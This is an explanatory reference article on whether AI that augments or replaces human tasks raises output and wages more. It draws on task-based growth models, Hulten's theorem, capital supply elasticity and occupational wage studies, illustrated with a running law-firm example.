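# How AI That Augments or Replaces Human Work Affects Economic Growth

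## What does it mean for AI to augment or to replace a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects economic growth largely through the work that people do. It can help a person with a task, which economists call augmentation, or do the task in the person's place, which they call automation. Economists study how each affects output, wages and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude. A smaller literature asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

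Most of this work uses task-based models. In older models, output was a function of total labour and total capital, and every new technology made one or both more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that much technology instead expands the set of tasks machines can do. An industrial robot, for example, adds welding to that set rather than making a welder better at welding. The idea goes back to a 1998 growth model by Joseph Zeira. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treating AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip.

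### Jobs, tasks and output

A job is a bundle of tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also talks to patients, manages staff and keeps up with research. A lawyer reviews contracts, advises clients, negotiates and supervises juniors. Korinek and colleagues distinguish a task, which is a type of work such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one particular contract. They need the distinction because AI spreads unevenly. A firm may, for example, give some contracts to an AI system and leave others to its lawyers.

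The basic model has two layers. In the lower one, labour or capital produces each task:

amount of the task = (productivity of labour × hours of labour) + (productivity of capital × units of capital)

The plus sign makes labour and capital perfect substitutes within the task. An hour of a lawyer's time and some quantity of computing can each produce one reviewed contract, and the firm picks whichever costs less. If the lawyer costs $120 an hour and an equally good AI system costs $150 per contract, the firm keeps using the lawyer. If the system's cost falls to $80, the firm switches to the system.

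The upper layer combines the tasks into final output. In an example from Acemoglu and Restrepo, making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. These tasks complement one another, since more weaving is of little use without more yarn. Machines and people can therefore be perfect substitutes in any single task and still complement each other in the economy as a whole, because they end up doing different tasks.

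### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution across tasks, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

Suppose a law firm's output depends equally on contract reviews (R) and client advice (C):

output = [½R^((σ−1)/σ) + ½C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

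When σ is 1, output is the square root of R × C. Both quantities start at 1, so output does too. The number of reviews then grows while the amount of advice stays at 1.

| Contract reviews | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.00 | 30.25 |

With σ at 0.5, even a hundredfold increase in reviews does not quite double output, and no larger increase would. Client advice has become a weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output however much the other tasks improve. With σ at 2, the firm could produce some output without any advice. The choice of σ makes little difference to output when reviews double, but a very large difference when they increase many times over.

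Economists do not know σ well. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge other estimates above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8, an estimate of how easily an industry swaps capital for labour; in their model, this elasticity equals σ. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, also assume σ is below one, but show that it generally differs from the elasticity between capital and labour, because a change in wages also moves some tasks from one kind of worker to another or to machines. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour are therefore only indirect evidence about σ.

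### Productivity, the labour share, and level and growth effects

Output can rise because an economy uses more labour and capital, or because it gets more out of what it uses. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the second by dividing output by a total of labour and capital, weighted by their shares of income. If output grows by 3 percent in a year while labour grows by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income, TFP growth is 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = 1.2 percent.

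The 60 percent in that sum is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues use 60 percent as the conventional figure for the United States. The rest is the capital share. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If AI raises output per worker by 10 percent while the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, the average wage rises by only 4.5 percent.

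A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect makes output keep growing faster. If an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, a technology with a level effect that adds 10 percent to output over five years would lift growth to about 4 percent during those years. Growth would then return to 2 percent, and output would stay 10 percent above its old path. A technology with a growth effect might instead raise growth from 2 to 3 percent permanently. This would add only 5 percent to output after five years, but 63 percent after fifty. The level effect could therefore easily look larger in a few years of data.

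The predicted effect of automation on growth depends on the model. In the simplest version of Zeira's model, where σ is one, a lasting rise in the share of automated tasks permanently raises the growth rate, because part of the extra output becomes capital, which then does more of the work. Aghion and colleagues point out that this prediction fits the twentieth century badly, since growth rates stayed roughly constant while automation continued.

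### Augmentation, automation and new tasks

Augmentation means that AI makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still performs. The lawyer in the earlier example reviews a contract in an hour for $120. With a tool that marks the unusual clauses, the lawyer finishes in 40 minutes and the review costs $80, excluding the price of the tool. Automation means that capital performs a task a worker used to perform. In this case, an AI system reviews the contract, and the firm pays $80 to use it.

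The prices match on purpose. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI likewise lowers the cost of an instance by the same proportion whether a person or a machine performs it. Under augmentation the worker receives the $80 as a wage, while under automation it goes to the system's owner as income.

New tasks are ones people perform that did not exist before. For example, a law firm might start to certify to its clients how often its review system misses a clause. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite database design and computer security, which exist because of the same computers that took over other office tasks. They call it "displacement" when machines take over workers' tasks and "reinstatement" when workers gain new ones.

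When the firm later swaps its review system for a better one, no worker loses a task, because a machine was already doing it. Acemoglu and colleagues class this as capital-augmenting technology. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add another category, simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. With the clause-marking tool, a paralegal can review contracts that used to need a lawyer. A person still performs the task, so formally this is augmentation that favours less skilled workers, even though the lawyer may lose the work.

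### Hard cases

Augmentation can reduce employment in the task it improves. Suppose the law firm above, with σ at 0.5, splits 100 hours evenly between reviews and advice, then gets a tool that doubles the number of contracts a lawyer can review in an hour. To get the most output from its 100 hours, the firm now spends about 41 on reviews and 59 on advice. It reviews 66 percent more contracts in 17 percent fewer hours, and its output rises by 37 percent. Korinek and colleagues give the general rule that when a task becomes cheaper, extra demand for it takes back roughly a fraction σ of the labour saved, and the rest is free for other work. With σ at 2, the same tool would draw labour into reviewing, which would take 67 of the 100 hours. At the other extreme, a company's legal department with a fixed pile of contracts has no use for extra reviews and can cut reviewing hours by half. In all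 these cases a person still reviews every contract, so a fall in headcount does not by itself show that a machine has taken over the task.

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that tools that make workers more productive can lower their pay if demand for the task responds little to its price, whereas new tasks raise pay. They therefore advise against using "augmenting technology" as a label for everything that works alongside people.

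In other jobs, AI or software takes over some tasks and changes the value of the remaining work. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that computers could do. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their number rose by 175 percent. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, which left accounting clerks with the harder work of reconciling accounts, which fewer people can do. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing calculations, so inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking, which most people can do.

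In the statistical paper behind the essay, Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed an occupation's inexpert tasks, and lowered wages and increased employment where it removed the expert ones. The data cover computerisation before today's AI, and the measure of expertise is rough, since they infer it from how specialised the words in a task's description are. For lawyers, the effect would depend on which tasks AI takes over. If AI checks the standard clauses, negotiation and judgement fill more of the day and the job becomes harder to enter. If AI instead supplies the judgement, more people can do the remaining work, and the job pays less. AI automates a task in both cases, though a lawyer whose pay rises may well describe it as help. Korinek and colleagues omit this mechanism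 because their model treats all workers within a group of occupations as alike.

Whether AI augments or replaces a task also depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. The clause-marking tool augments contract review if the review is one task, but if finding unusual clauses and judging them are separate tasks, the tool automates the first.

The same problem returns when AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, do a task and a person only checks the result. Suppose an agent reviews the contract and a lawyer spends ten minutes checking its report. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the programming and servicing of a machine as separate tasks that people still perform. Checking fits naturally with these, so we could say that capital does the review and labour does the check. We could equally describe the review as a single task in which the lawyer has become six times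 as productive. The firm pays $20 in wages on either description. Treating the check as a separate task has the advantage of showing the limit on cost savings, because if every contract needs a ten-minute check, no improvement in the agent can bring the cost of a contract below $20. Acemoglu and colleagues divide tasks cleanly between machines and people, but they state that their results still hold if machines need operators, as long as the operators' share of the cost is small. Ten minutes of checking may meet that condition, but fifty minutes would not, and it would be misleading to call that review automated.

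### Conversations and tasks

Studies of how people use AI often give the same two words a different meaning. The *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, classifies conversations with Claude. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, either in a single instruction ("translate this document") or in a short loop of corrections. Growth models classify tasks by who or what performs them in production, which a conversation may not show. A lawyer who pastes in a contract, asks for a list of odd clauses and then works through the contract for 40 minutes has had an automated conversation but performed an augmented task. Conversely, a shop owner who goes over a lease with Claude in twenty rounds of questions, and so never hires a lawyer, has had a collaborative conversation that replaced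 paid legal work.

Whether AI augments or replaces a person's work depends on the product as well as the task. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Neither number measures how much people rewrote the text afterwards.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which sorts tasks by country, counts AI assistance as augmentation only if it reduces the human labour needed for a sizeable part of the task. A tool that made the lawyer's reviews more accurate but no faster would not qualify, even though better work from the same hours would ordinarily count as higher productivity.

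These differences affect forecasts. In their mildest scenario, Korinek and colleagues, who published their model through Anthropic's own institute, assume that capital performs half of AI-performed task instances outright. They based this share on Anthropic's data, which showed automated patterns in about half of the use of its chat site and in 77 percent of business use through its programming interface. They label the share an assumption, and Anthropic's data can't establish it because they count conversations, while the model weights each task by the wages that employers pay for it. If businesses automate many quick, low-paid tasks and keep people on the well-paid ones, automated tasks will make up most conversations but less than half of the wage bill.

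## Does output rise more when AI replaces workers or when it helps them?

If AI cuts the cost of a contract review from $120 to $80, the law firm saves $40 whether a lawyer or a machine does the review. TFP rises with that saving, so to a first approximation it rises equally in both cases. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, rises more when machines take over the work, because the economy then uses more capital. Korinek and colleagues derive both results in one model. The equal rise in TFP depends on assumptions that other economists have dropped, and their results sometimes favour automation and sometimes augmentation.

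### The productivity gain

The derivation starts from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When the cost of one activity falls slightly, TFP rises by the percentage fall multiplied by spending on that activity as a share of GDP. If a country spends 5 percent of its GDP on contract review, a 1 percent fall in the cost of a review raises TFP by 0.05 percent. The country can produce everything it produced before with 0.05 percent fewer resources, and it can use the rest to produce more. Firms will also change the number of contracts they review, but this adds almost nothing at first because they had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks, and small departures from that mix barely change its cost. The theorem assumes an efficient economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

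Korinek and colleagues apply the theorem to every task that AI affects and add up the results:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × fraction of tasks affected × fraction of their instances done with AI × cost saving per instance

Both fractions weight tasks by the wages that employers paid for them before AI. In the paper's main example for 2030, the labour share is 0.6, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, and firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks. The saving is 0.45 in logarithms, so the cost of an instance falls by 36 percent. The TFP gain is then 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. For every $100 of output, employers pay $60 in wages, of which $18 goes to tasks that AI affects, including $7.20 for instances where firms use it. Multiplying that $7.20 by the saving of 0.45 gives a gain of about $3.24.

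The inputs for 2030 are assumptions, but their starting points come from data. The mid-2026 figure for affected tasks, 14 percent, is based on how people in each occupation use Claude, and the figure for instances, 10 percent, is based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. The saving, 0.35, comes from field trials and from firms at the frontier of AI use. With these values, the same formula gives a TFP gain of only 0.3 percent so far. The saving may be the hardest input to estimate, since data from conversations with Claude give a value of 1.6, more than four times as large.

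The formula doesn't distinguish between augmentation and automation because it assumes that both save the same amount. That assumption is a simplification rather than a finding about AI. If AI agents cut the cost of a review by 60 percent while assistants cut it by 20 percent, the same formula would give a larger gain from automation. The derivation does show that replacing a worker has no productivity benefit beyond the money it saves.

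### Why GDP still differs

If the workforce does not change, output per worker grows by the TFP gain plus the capital share times the growth of capital. Augmentation adds little capital, because the lawyer still does the review and receives the wage. Automation moves the entire cost of the review to capital, even if the saving is small. The lawyer then does other work, so the economy gains the output of that work while the machine does the reviewing.

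The extra demand for machines raises the rental price of capital, which is what a firm pays to use a unit of capital for a year. In the model, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in this price. This ratio is called the elasticity of capital supply, or ε. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 by halving a published long-run estimate. They still consider this high for a period of about five years, but much of the capital that automates office work is computing equipment, which draws funding from investors around the world and takes a year or two to install.

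To compare the two forms of AI directly, suppose that firms use AI only to augment workers, or only to automate, and that no new tasks appear. Let q be the fraction of all labour's task instances that firms do with AI (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12), a the saving (0.45) and ψ the fraction of those instances that are automated, which is 0 or 1 here. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks, set at 0.5. The authors' first-order equations, which are approximations for small changes, then become:

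change in rental price ≈ [qa + (1 − (1 − σ)a) × ψq ÷ capital share] ÷ [ε + σ ÷ labour share]

change in wage ≈ qa − (capital share ÷ labour share) × change in rental price

change in output per worker ≈ qa + ψq − (1 − σ)ψqa − σ × (capital share ÷ labour share) × change in rental price

Under pure augmentation, every term with ψ disappears. The rental price rises by 0.054 ÷ 3.833 = 0.014, and output per worker rises by 0.054 − 0.005 = 0.049. Under pure automation, the rental price rises by (0.054 + 0.2325) ÷ 3.833 = 0.075, and output per worker rises by 0.054 + 0.120 − 0.027 − 0.025 = 0.122. The 0.120 is the work that capital takes over. The 0.027 is subtracted because tasks complement each other, so cheap automated tasks cannot fully make up for those that still need people.

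The results in the table are this reference's own calculations from the authors' equations. They are in log points, which are nearly the same as percentages for small changes.

| Change from the path without AI | Pure augmentation | Pure automation |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Capital stock | +4.2 | +22.4 |
| Output per worker | +4.9 | +12.2 |
| Average wage | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Labour share (60 percent before) | 59.7 percent | 53.3 percent |

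Capital accounts for the whole difference in output. Its share of income is 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.7 points under augmentation and 0.4 × 22.4 = 9.0 points under automation, while TFP adds 3.2 points in both cases. By the equations, output would rise by only those 3.2 points if the economy could add no capital. If it could add any amount at an unchanged rental price, output would rise by 5.4 points under augmentation and 14.7 under automation.

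Someone therefore has to finance the extra machines that automation uses and replace them as they wear out. In the model, capital is worth about three and a half years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, so replacement takes about 17 percent of GDP before AI arrives. Pure automation makes the capital stock 25 percent larger, which adds 4.4 percent of GDP to yearly replacement costs. By this reference's own calculation, subtracting the added replacement cost reduces the gain in output from 13.0 to 8.6 percent under pure automation and from 5.1 to 4.3 percent under pure augmentation. Automation still has the larger gain, but its lead shrinks by almost half. Workers get none of that lead, because the average wage rises by less under automation than under augmentation. All of it, and more, goes to the owners of capital, some of whom may live abroad.

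The first-order equations are less reliable for wages than for output. The model's exact solution gives output gains of 4.5 and 12.3 points, close to those in the table. In that solution, wages rise 4.0 points under augmentation and fall 1.0 point under automation, so the +0.4 in the table is best read as roughly zero. In the authors' version of the example, three quarters of the AI-performed instances are automated and some new tasks appear, and GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI.

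### Large savings

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. In the 2030 example, the exact TFP gain is 2.9 percent, slightly below the formula's 3.2 percent. When σ is 0.5, firms spend a smaller share of their budget on a task as it becomes cheaper, so each further cut in its cost adds less to total output. The gap widens as AI improves. If firms used AI for 30 percent of labour's task instances, with a saving of 0.80, the formula would give a gain of 14.4 log points, while the exact gain would be 12.2.

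This correction is the same for augmentation and automation because the exact formula of Korinek and colleagues uses pre-AI prices for every saving. But automation makes capital more expensive relative to labour, which reduces the saving from using capital. In the exact solution for pure automation, an automated review that would have cost 36 percent less than a lawyer's at the old prices costs only about 31 percent less. By this reference's calculation, the TFP gain at actual prices is about a tenth smaller under pure automation than under pure augmentation. This difference favours augmentation, but it is small compared with the effect of capital on GDP, which favours automation.

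### Short-staffed tasks

Korinek and colleagues treat the workers within a group of occupations as alike, so no task in the group stays short of people for long in their model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) drop this assumption in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*. They build two models without capital or automation, in which AI only gives workers better tools.

In one model, a tool changes which tasks a person can do with a given set of skills, and workers move between tasks in response to wages. Productivity depends heavily on the tasks with the fewest workers, because these become bottlenecks, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A better tool can therefore raise productivity and either raise or lower inequality.

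Suppose the law firm's staff have 100 hours, but few of them can negotiate, so they spend 80 hours on reviews and 20 on negotiation, which is the bottleneck. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on the two tasks, the firm produces 32 units. A tool that makes reviewing 50 percent faster raises output by only 7 percent. A tool that lets some reviewers negotiate, moving 10 hours from reviews to negotiation, raises output by 31 percent, although nobody works faster. An AI system that did 10 hours' worth of negotiation by itself would raise output by 36 percent, before the cost of the system. In this firm, which task AI improves matters much more than whether it helps a person or replaces one.

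In the other model by Agrawal and colleagues, the productivity gain from AI is larger when more people know how to use it. Technical progress widens the range of tasks in which this expertise is useful. Two countries with the same AI systems could get different gains from augmentation if one has more people with this expertise. Hulten's formula can include this difference through the fraction of instances done with AI and the saving on each, but it cannot predict either number.

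### Chains of automated steps

In the formula, the saving on one task does not depend on how firms do the next task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that it often does, because a person who uses AI has to check the result. They describe production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. AI can also do several steps in a row, with the worker checking only the final output.

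They give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps, with the data scientist checking only the report. The human time this takes is:

expected time = time to instruct and check one attempt ÷ probability that AI gets every step in the chain right

Suppose a job has three middle steps that each take 12 minutes by hand. An attempt with AI takes 10 minutes of the worker's time, whether it covers one step or all three, and AI gets each step right 80 percent of the time. If any step fails, the worker starts the whole attempt again, so the average time is 10 minutes divided by the chance that every step succeeds. Using AI for one step takes 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average, slightly longer than by hand. Using it for all three takes 10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 19.5 minutes,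 compared with 36 by hand, so AI should do all three steps even though a person is faster at each one alone.

The gains also arrive suddenly. At a success rate of 60 percent, the full chain would take 46 minutes and shorter chains would not save time either, so the data scientist would do everything by hand in 36 minutes. Raising the success rate from 40 to 60 percent would therefore save no time, but raising it from 60 to 80 percent would cut the work to under 20 minutes. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why new technologies often bring little benefit until firms reorganise around them.

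Chaining gives automation an advantage in productivity itself, because automated steps need no separate check. The size of the advantage depends on the strong assumption that checking the final output takes no longer when AI has done more of the work behind it. A reader can spot a clumsy sentence in a report but may not notice that AI chose the wrong data two steps earlier. If a proper check of the three-step chain took 20 minutes instead of 10, the expected time would rise to 39 minutes, and doing the work by hand would be quicker again.

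Demirer and colleagues combined a database of American occupations with ratings of which tasks AI could do and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use it for. They found that the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other in a job. Workers use AI for fewer steps in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered than in jobs where they are grouped together. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do the step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring ones. These findings fit the theory, but a language model supplied the order of the steps, and the data show where people use AI, not how much time or money they save.

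### When firms choose between the two

In practice, firms can often choose whether AI augments or automates work, whereas Korinek and colleagues treat this as determined by the technology in each instance. *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) models the firm's choice for an economy of 45 industries and 97 occupations. Firms pick the cheapest of three ways to do a task: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI. The cost of AI services is mostly for computing equipment, software services and electricity.

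The authors use scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, for how much of each occupation's work AI could augment or automate. Averaged over all workers, the scores are 64 percent for augmentation and 38 percent for automation, with many tasks suited to both. When firms choose how to use AI, they augment 46.7 percent of tasks and automate 9.1 percent. People keep much of the work that AI could do alone because a worker with AI does it more cheaply.

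This choice makes the equal-saving assumption more reasonable. When augmenting and automating a task cost a firm nearly the same, switching between them hardly changes productivity, but the choice matters a great deal for tasks where one is much cheaper. Comparing pure augmentation with pure automation omits the savings that an economy limited to one form would lose on every task better suited to the other.

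In Lennox and Dixon's model, AI eventually raises GDP by 29.8 percent. Better ways of doing tasks contribute 10.1 percentage points of this, and additional capital contributes 19.7. Only 6.1 of those capital points come from equipment for newly automated tasks. Most of the rest comes from other kinds of capital, such as buildings, which expand along with the economy. Capital can grow this much because Lennox and Dixon hold its rate of return fixed, as if savers would finance any amount at that rate. Capital can therefore account for most of the rise in GDP even when firms augment five times as many tasks as they automate. The labour share still falls, from 60.0 to 52.4 percent.

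Consumption rises by only 16.2 percent, a little over half as much as GDP, because the economy has to raise investment from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP to build and maintain the larger capital stock. Living standards therefore rise much less than GDP, as in the comparison of gross and net output above.

The 29.8 percent is for an economy that has fully adopted generative AI, which Lennox and Dixon (2026) interpret as roughly two decades away in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, a longer version of the study. They also test how much the results depend on their assumptions. Assuming that very large savings are more common among tasks, rather than rare, roughly doubles the GDP gain. If the tasks best suited to augmentation are more often also those best suited to automation, firms augment more and automate less. Varying the elasticity of substitution across tasks between 0.25 and 0.75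 matters less. The agency's scores measure how many tasks AI could affect, not how much it would save on each, and Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that they have little data on how savings vary across tasks.

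## When does replacing workers lower their wages?

Automation raises output per worker but lowers the labour share, and the average wage is the product of the two. In log points, therefore:

change in average wage = change in output per worker + change in labour share

Korinek and colleagues use this identity throughout their model. It holds for any technology, so replacing workers lowers the average wage whenever the labour share falls by more than output per worker rises.

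### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute these changes to three forces. Displacement moves the pay for a task from workers to the owner of the machine that takes it over. The productivity effect, by contrast, raises demand for the tasks that people still do, because cheaper reviews lower the price of legal work and clients buy more of it or spend their savings elsewhere. Reinstatement, the arrival of new tasks for people, always raises labour demand and the labour share in their framework.

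In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) illustrate reinstatement with the Second Industrial Revolution. Railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers, but the new machines also created work for engineers, machinists, conductors, back-office staff and managers. But in their later study of industry data, they attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

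### So-so automation

Displacement depends on how much work machines take over, while the productivity effect depends on how much money this saves. A technology can therefore take over a lot of work but save very little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Suppose a lawyer's review of a contract costs $120 and a machine can do it for $103. The firm saves $17 per contract, while lawyers lose $120 of paid work and have to find other work. If the machine cost $54, lawyers would lose the same work, but the firm and its clients would have $66 per contract to spend on other things.

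The table extends this example to the whole economy, using the exact solution of the model by Korinek and colleagues. In this scenario, machines take over 12 percent of labour's task instances, no new tasks appear, and the elasticity of capital supply is 3. The calculations are this reference's own. Changes are in log points relative to the path without AI.

| Machine's cost for a $120 review | TFP | Output per worker | Labour share | Average wage |
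|---|---|---|---|---|
| $103 | +1.0 | +10.4 | −15.2 | −4.7 |
| $77 | +2.9 | +12.3 | −13.3 | −1.0 |
| $54 | +4.8 | +14.1 | −11.4 | +2.7 |

In every row, machines do the same tasks and the capital stock grows by about 22 points, so only the saving differs. In the top row, output per worker rises by 10 points, mostly because of the extra capital, but the labour share falls from 60 to 51.6 percent and the average wage also falls.

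In the top row, demand for machines also raises their rental price by nearly 8 percent, which raises the cost of a machine review from $103 to $111. Lower wages reduce the cost of a lawyer's review to $114, so the firm now saves only $3 per contract by using the machine. If the initial saving had been much smaller, some firms would have gone back to lawyers. This switching back limits how far so-so automation can push wages down.

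*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a simulated labour market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person, although no firm dismissed anyone in the second case. Firms filled vacancies with AI, and because AI saved them nothing, they had no reason to expand and hire more people. The number of workers displaced depended on how strongly customers responded to lower prices.

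### Why the supply of capital matters

In the table, wages fall because machines become more expensive to rent. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) study what happens if the rental price stays the same. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, of which workers receive $60 and the owners of capital $40. A new technology lets the same people and machines produce $103. At an unchanged rental price, the owners still receive $40, which leaves $63 for workers. Firms will then want more machines, but in a competitive market each extra machine earns only what it adds to output, so workers still receive $63. The average wage therefore rises by 5 percent, whether the technology automates tasks or augments workers.

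Replacing workers with machines cannot lower the average wage when capital is in perfectly elastic supply, meaning that investors will finance any number of machines at an unchanged return. People who lose tasks to machines move to other work, and investors add enough capital to keep that work at least as valuable as before.

If the rental price rises by 7.5 percent instead, the owners' $40 becomes $43 and workers are back at $60. Any larger increase cuts wages. In the top row of the table, the technology adds only about $1 to every $100 of output, so a 2.5 percent rise in the rental price would absorb the whole gain, and the actual rise is three times as large.

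Caselli and Manning also assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and investment goods that do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper, but if robots needed a scarce rare earth, for example, its owners could collect the gains instead of workers. Wages could also fall if new technology let firms raise their prices further above their costs. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have fully adjusted to a technology, so their result does not cover the years of adjustment.

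Korinek and colleagues derive how elastic the supply of capital must be for the average wage to rise. The threshold is higher when firms automate more of the work they do with AI, when fewer new tasks replace the automated ones, and when each automated instance saves less. Using the values from their main example for 2030, where one new task appears for every four automated, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.3. The threshold is 2.7 with pure automation and no new tasks, and about 10 for the $103 machine. Under pure augmentation, the average wage rises no matter how scarce capital is.

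How widely firms use AI does not appear in the formula, because wider use increases the gain and the loss of tasks in the same proportion. This is true only for small changes. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of labour's task instances by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on them, firms automate nine tenths of those instances, and no new tasks appear. The formula puts the threshold just below 1, but in the full model, with an elasticity of 1, the average wage is 9.2 percent below its path without AI. The formula therefore overestimates wages when AI takes over a lot of work quickly.

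| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage in 2030, main example | Average wage in 2030, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 percent | −9.2 percent |
| 3 | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 | +3.7 percent | +18.3 percent |
| Perfectly elastic | +5.6 percent | +30.1 percent |

The average wage in 2030 thus depends as much on the capital market as on AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the elasticity for this period. They also report a version of the main example that is much worse for workers, in which firms automate nine tenths of what they do with AI, no new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to find jobs elsewhere and the elasticity is 1. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring the income of the affected occupations would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

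Wages have a better chance of recovering over a longer period, because the economy can build more machines, but the recovery may be slow. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) model an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. In the main version of their model, automation raises growth and inequality, and real wages fall in the short run.

### Workers whose tasks AI takes over

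Average wages can rise while the wages of the people most exposed to AI fall. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). In their extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less and everyone else earns 33.6 percent more. Electricians and care workers gain because the economy needs more of their work as output grows, and people cannot move into these occupations quickly. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which could lower some of these workers' wages too.

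When wages adjust slowly, AI lowers them less but puts more people out of work. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would fall by 42 percent, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but those still in work would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI. Wage data alone could therefore make AI look harmless to an occupation that is losing jobs.

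Caselli and Manning show that if workers could move freely between occupations, all of them would gain from new technology, because if one occupation's pay fell, workers would leave it until its pay recovered. They consider free movement a fair approximation over long periods, since employment has shifted enormously between occupations while relative wages have changed much less. The assumption is less accurate for a fifty-year-old lawyer than for someone still choosing a career.

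The effect on wages also depends on which part of a job AI automates. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) assumes that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. Under these assumptions, automating the easy tasks raises pay by shutting out people who can't do the harder ones, as with the accounting clerks described earlier. Automating the hard tasks lets more people in and lowers pay, as with the inventory clerks.

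To test the theory, they compared official descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning, and counted tasks without a close match as removed or added. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent relative to other occupations. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with a wage increase of about 3 percent. Once they accounted for expertise, they found no clear fall in wages in occupations that lost tasks, so the number of an occupation's tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to what will happen to its pay.

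When the average wage in an occupation rises, the people who used to work in it don't necessarily earn more. About half a million bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs disappeared between 1980 and 2018, and the higher average wage includes only the clerks who stayed or joined. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the lost jobs. Firms needed a limited amount of bookkeeping, and fewer clerks could do it as they became more productive.

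Simplifying tasks also lets less skilled people into an occupation, without automating anything. Althoff and Reichardt estimate how workers' skills affect their productivity from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey. They use language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent.

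Automation and augmentation produce most of the rise in average wages, while simplification produces most of the fall in inequality. Verbal skills lose the most value, and manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. At the law firm, a law degree would add less to a worker's pay. In the longer run, simplification leads workers to build less skill, because people learn by doing demanding tasks.

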